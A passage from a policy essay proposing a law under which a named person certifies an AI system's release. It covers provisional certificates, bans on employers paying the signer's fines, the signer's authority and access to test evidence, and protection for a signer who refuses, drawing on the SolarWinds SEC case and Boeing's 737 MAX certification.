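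The specimen lets the signer list incomplete tests and release the system anyway, if she can still defend her judgment. For an urgent fix, the law could accept a provisional certificate that names the remaining checks and expires within days. Both measures would remove the delays that serve only to protect the signer, though neither would satisfy someone who thinks any review is too slow.

People might stop writing warnings down if those warnings can be used against them. In 2023 the SEC personally sued Timothy Brown, SolarWinds's head of information security, in what Frantz Ward describes as its first case against an individual in that job. The SEC alleged that the company's public security statement did not match its practices, and that internal presentations Brown had prepared documented the gap. In 2024 a judge let fraud claims over the statement proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November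 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for two years.

The presentations were damaging because the public statement allegedly contradicted them, but a security chief could still conclude that it is safer not to write such presentations. A signer who attaches the warnings she received removes that contradiction, and the specimen makes missing paperwork a risk for her. Companies would still worry that plaintiffs' lawyers would use the attachments. The law could let companies file them confidentially with the regulator, but the public would then be less able to judge the certificate.

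An employer can promise to reimburse its staff for legal losses (an indemnity) or buy insurance for them. If the employer or insurer pays the fine, the signer loses little by being careless. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority therefore prohibits the firms it regulates from paying, or insuring against, the fines it imposes on their staff.

The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from using contracts to unreasonably limit their liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's summary. A certification law could similarly void any promise to reimburse a signer's fine.

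A rule against employers paying a signer's fines should still let them pay her legal costs, because an innocent signer may need an expensive defense. The employer could recover the money if a court found that she had lied. A company could still get around the rule by paying her more in advance, but nobody else can serve a suspension or ban for her, so those penalties are more reliable than fines.

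### Authority, evidence and protection

Punishing a signer is fair only if she could have acted differently. Singhal's three measures of responsibility suggest that the company must first give her knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene.

The signer needs the power to refuse a release. If the chief executive overrules her, he should have to sign the certificate himself and attach her reasons for refusing. He, rather than she, would then be responsible for the release.

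The signer also needs access to test logs, incident reports, unredacted findings from outside testers, and the staff who ran the evaluations. If an employee hides a failed test from her, the law should punish the employee and excuse her if she made the required checks. Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot who said nobody had told him about the redesign of the flight-control software, would have had a clearer defense under such a rule, at least for what he told the FAA before he learned of the redesign.

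The chief executive could certify these conditions separately: "I gave the signer the authority, access, staff and time she asked for, except as listed." He would know whether that was true, because it describes his own conduct. The statement would also cover Tsetis's complaint about underfunded safety teams without making a court decide how large a safety team should be. If the signer had asked for ten more testers and received two, he would have to list the other eight as an exception.

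A signer needs protection from the kind of retaliation that some of Boeing's authorized representatives feared. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but someone who refuses to sign without alleging a danger or a violation might not qualify. A certification law could protect the refusal and require the company to report it to the regulator within a day or two. If the company then dismissed the signer, cut her bonus or moved her to another job within a year, it would have to prove that it had a reason other than her refusal.
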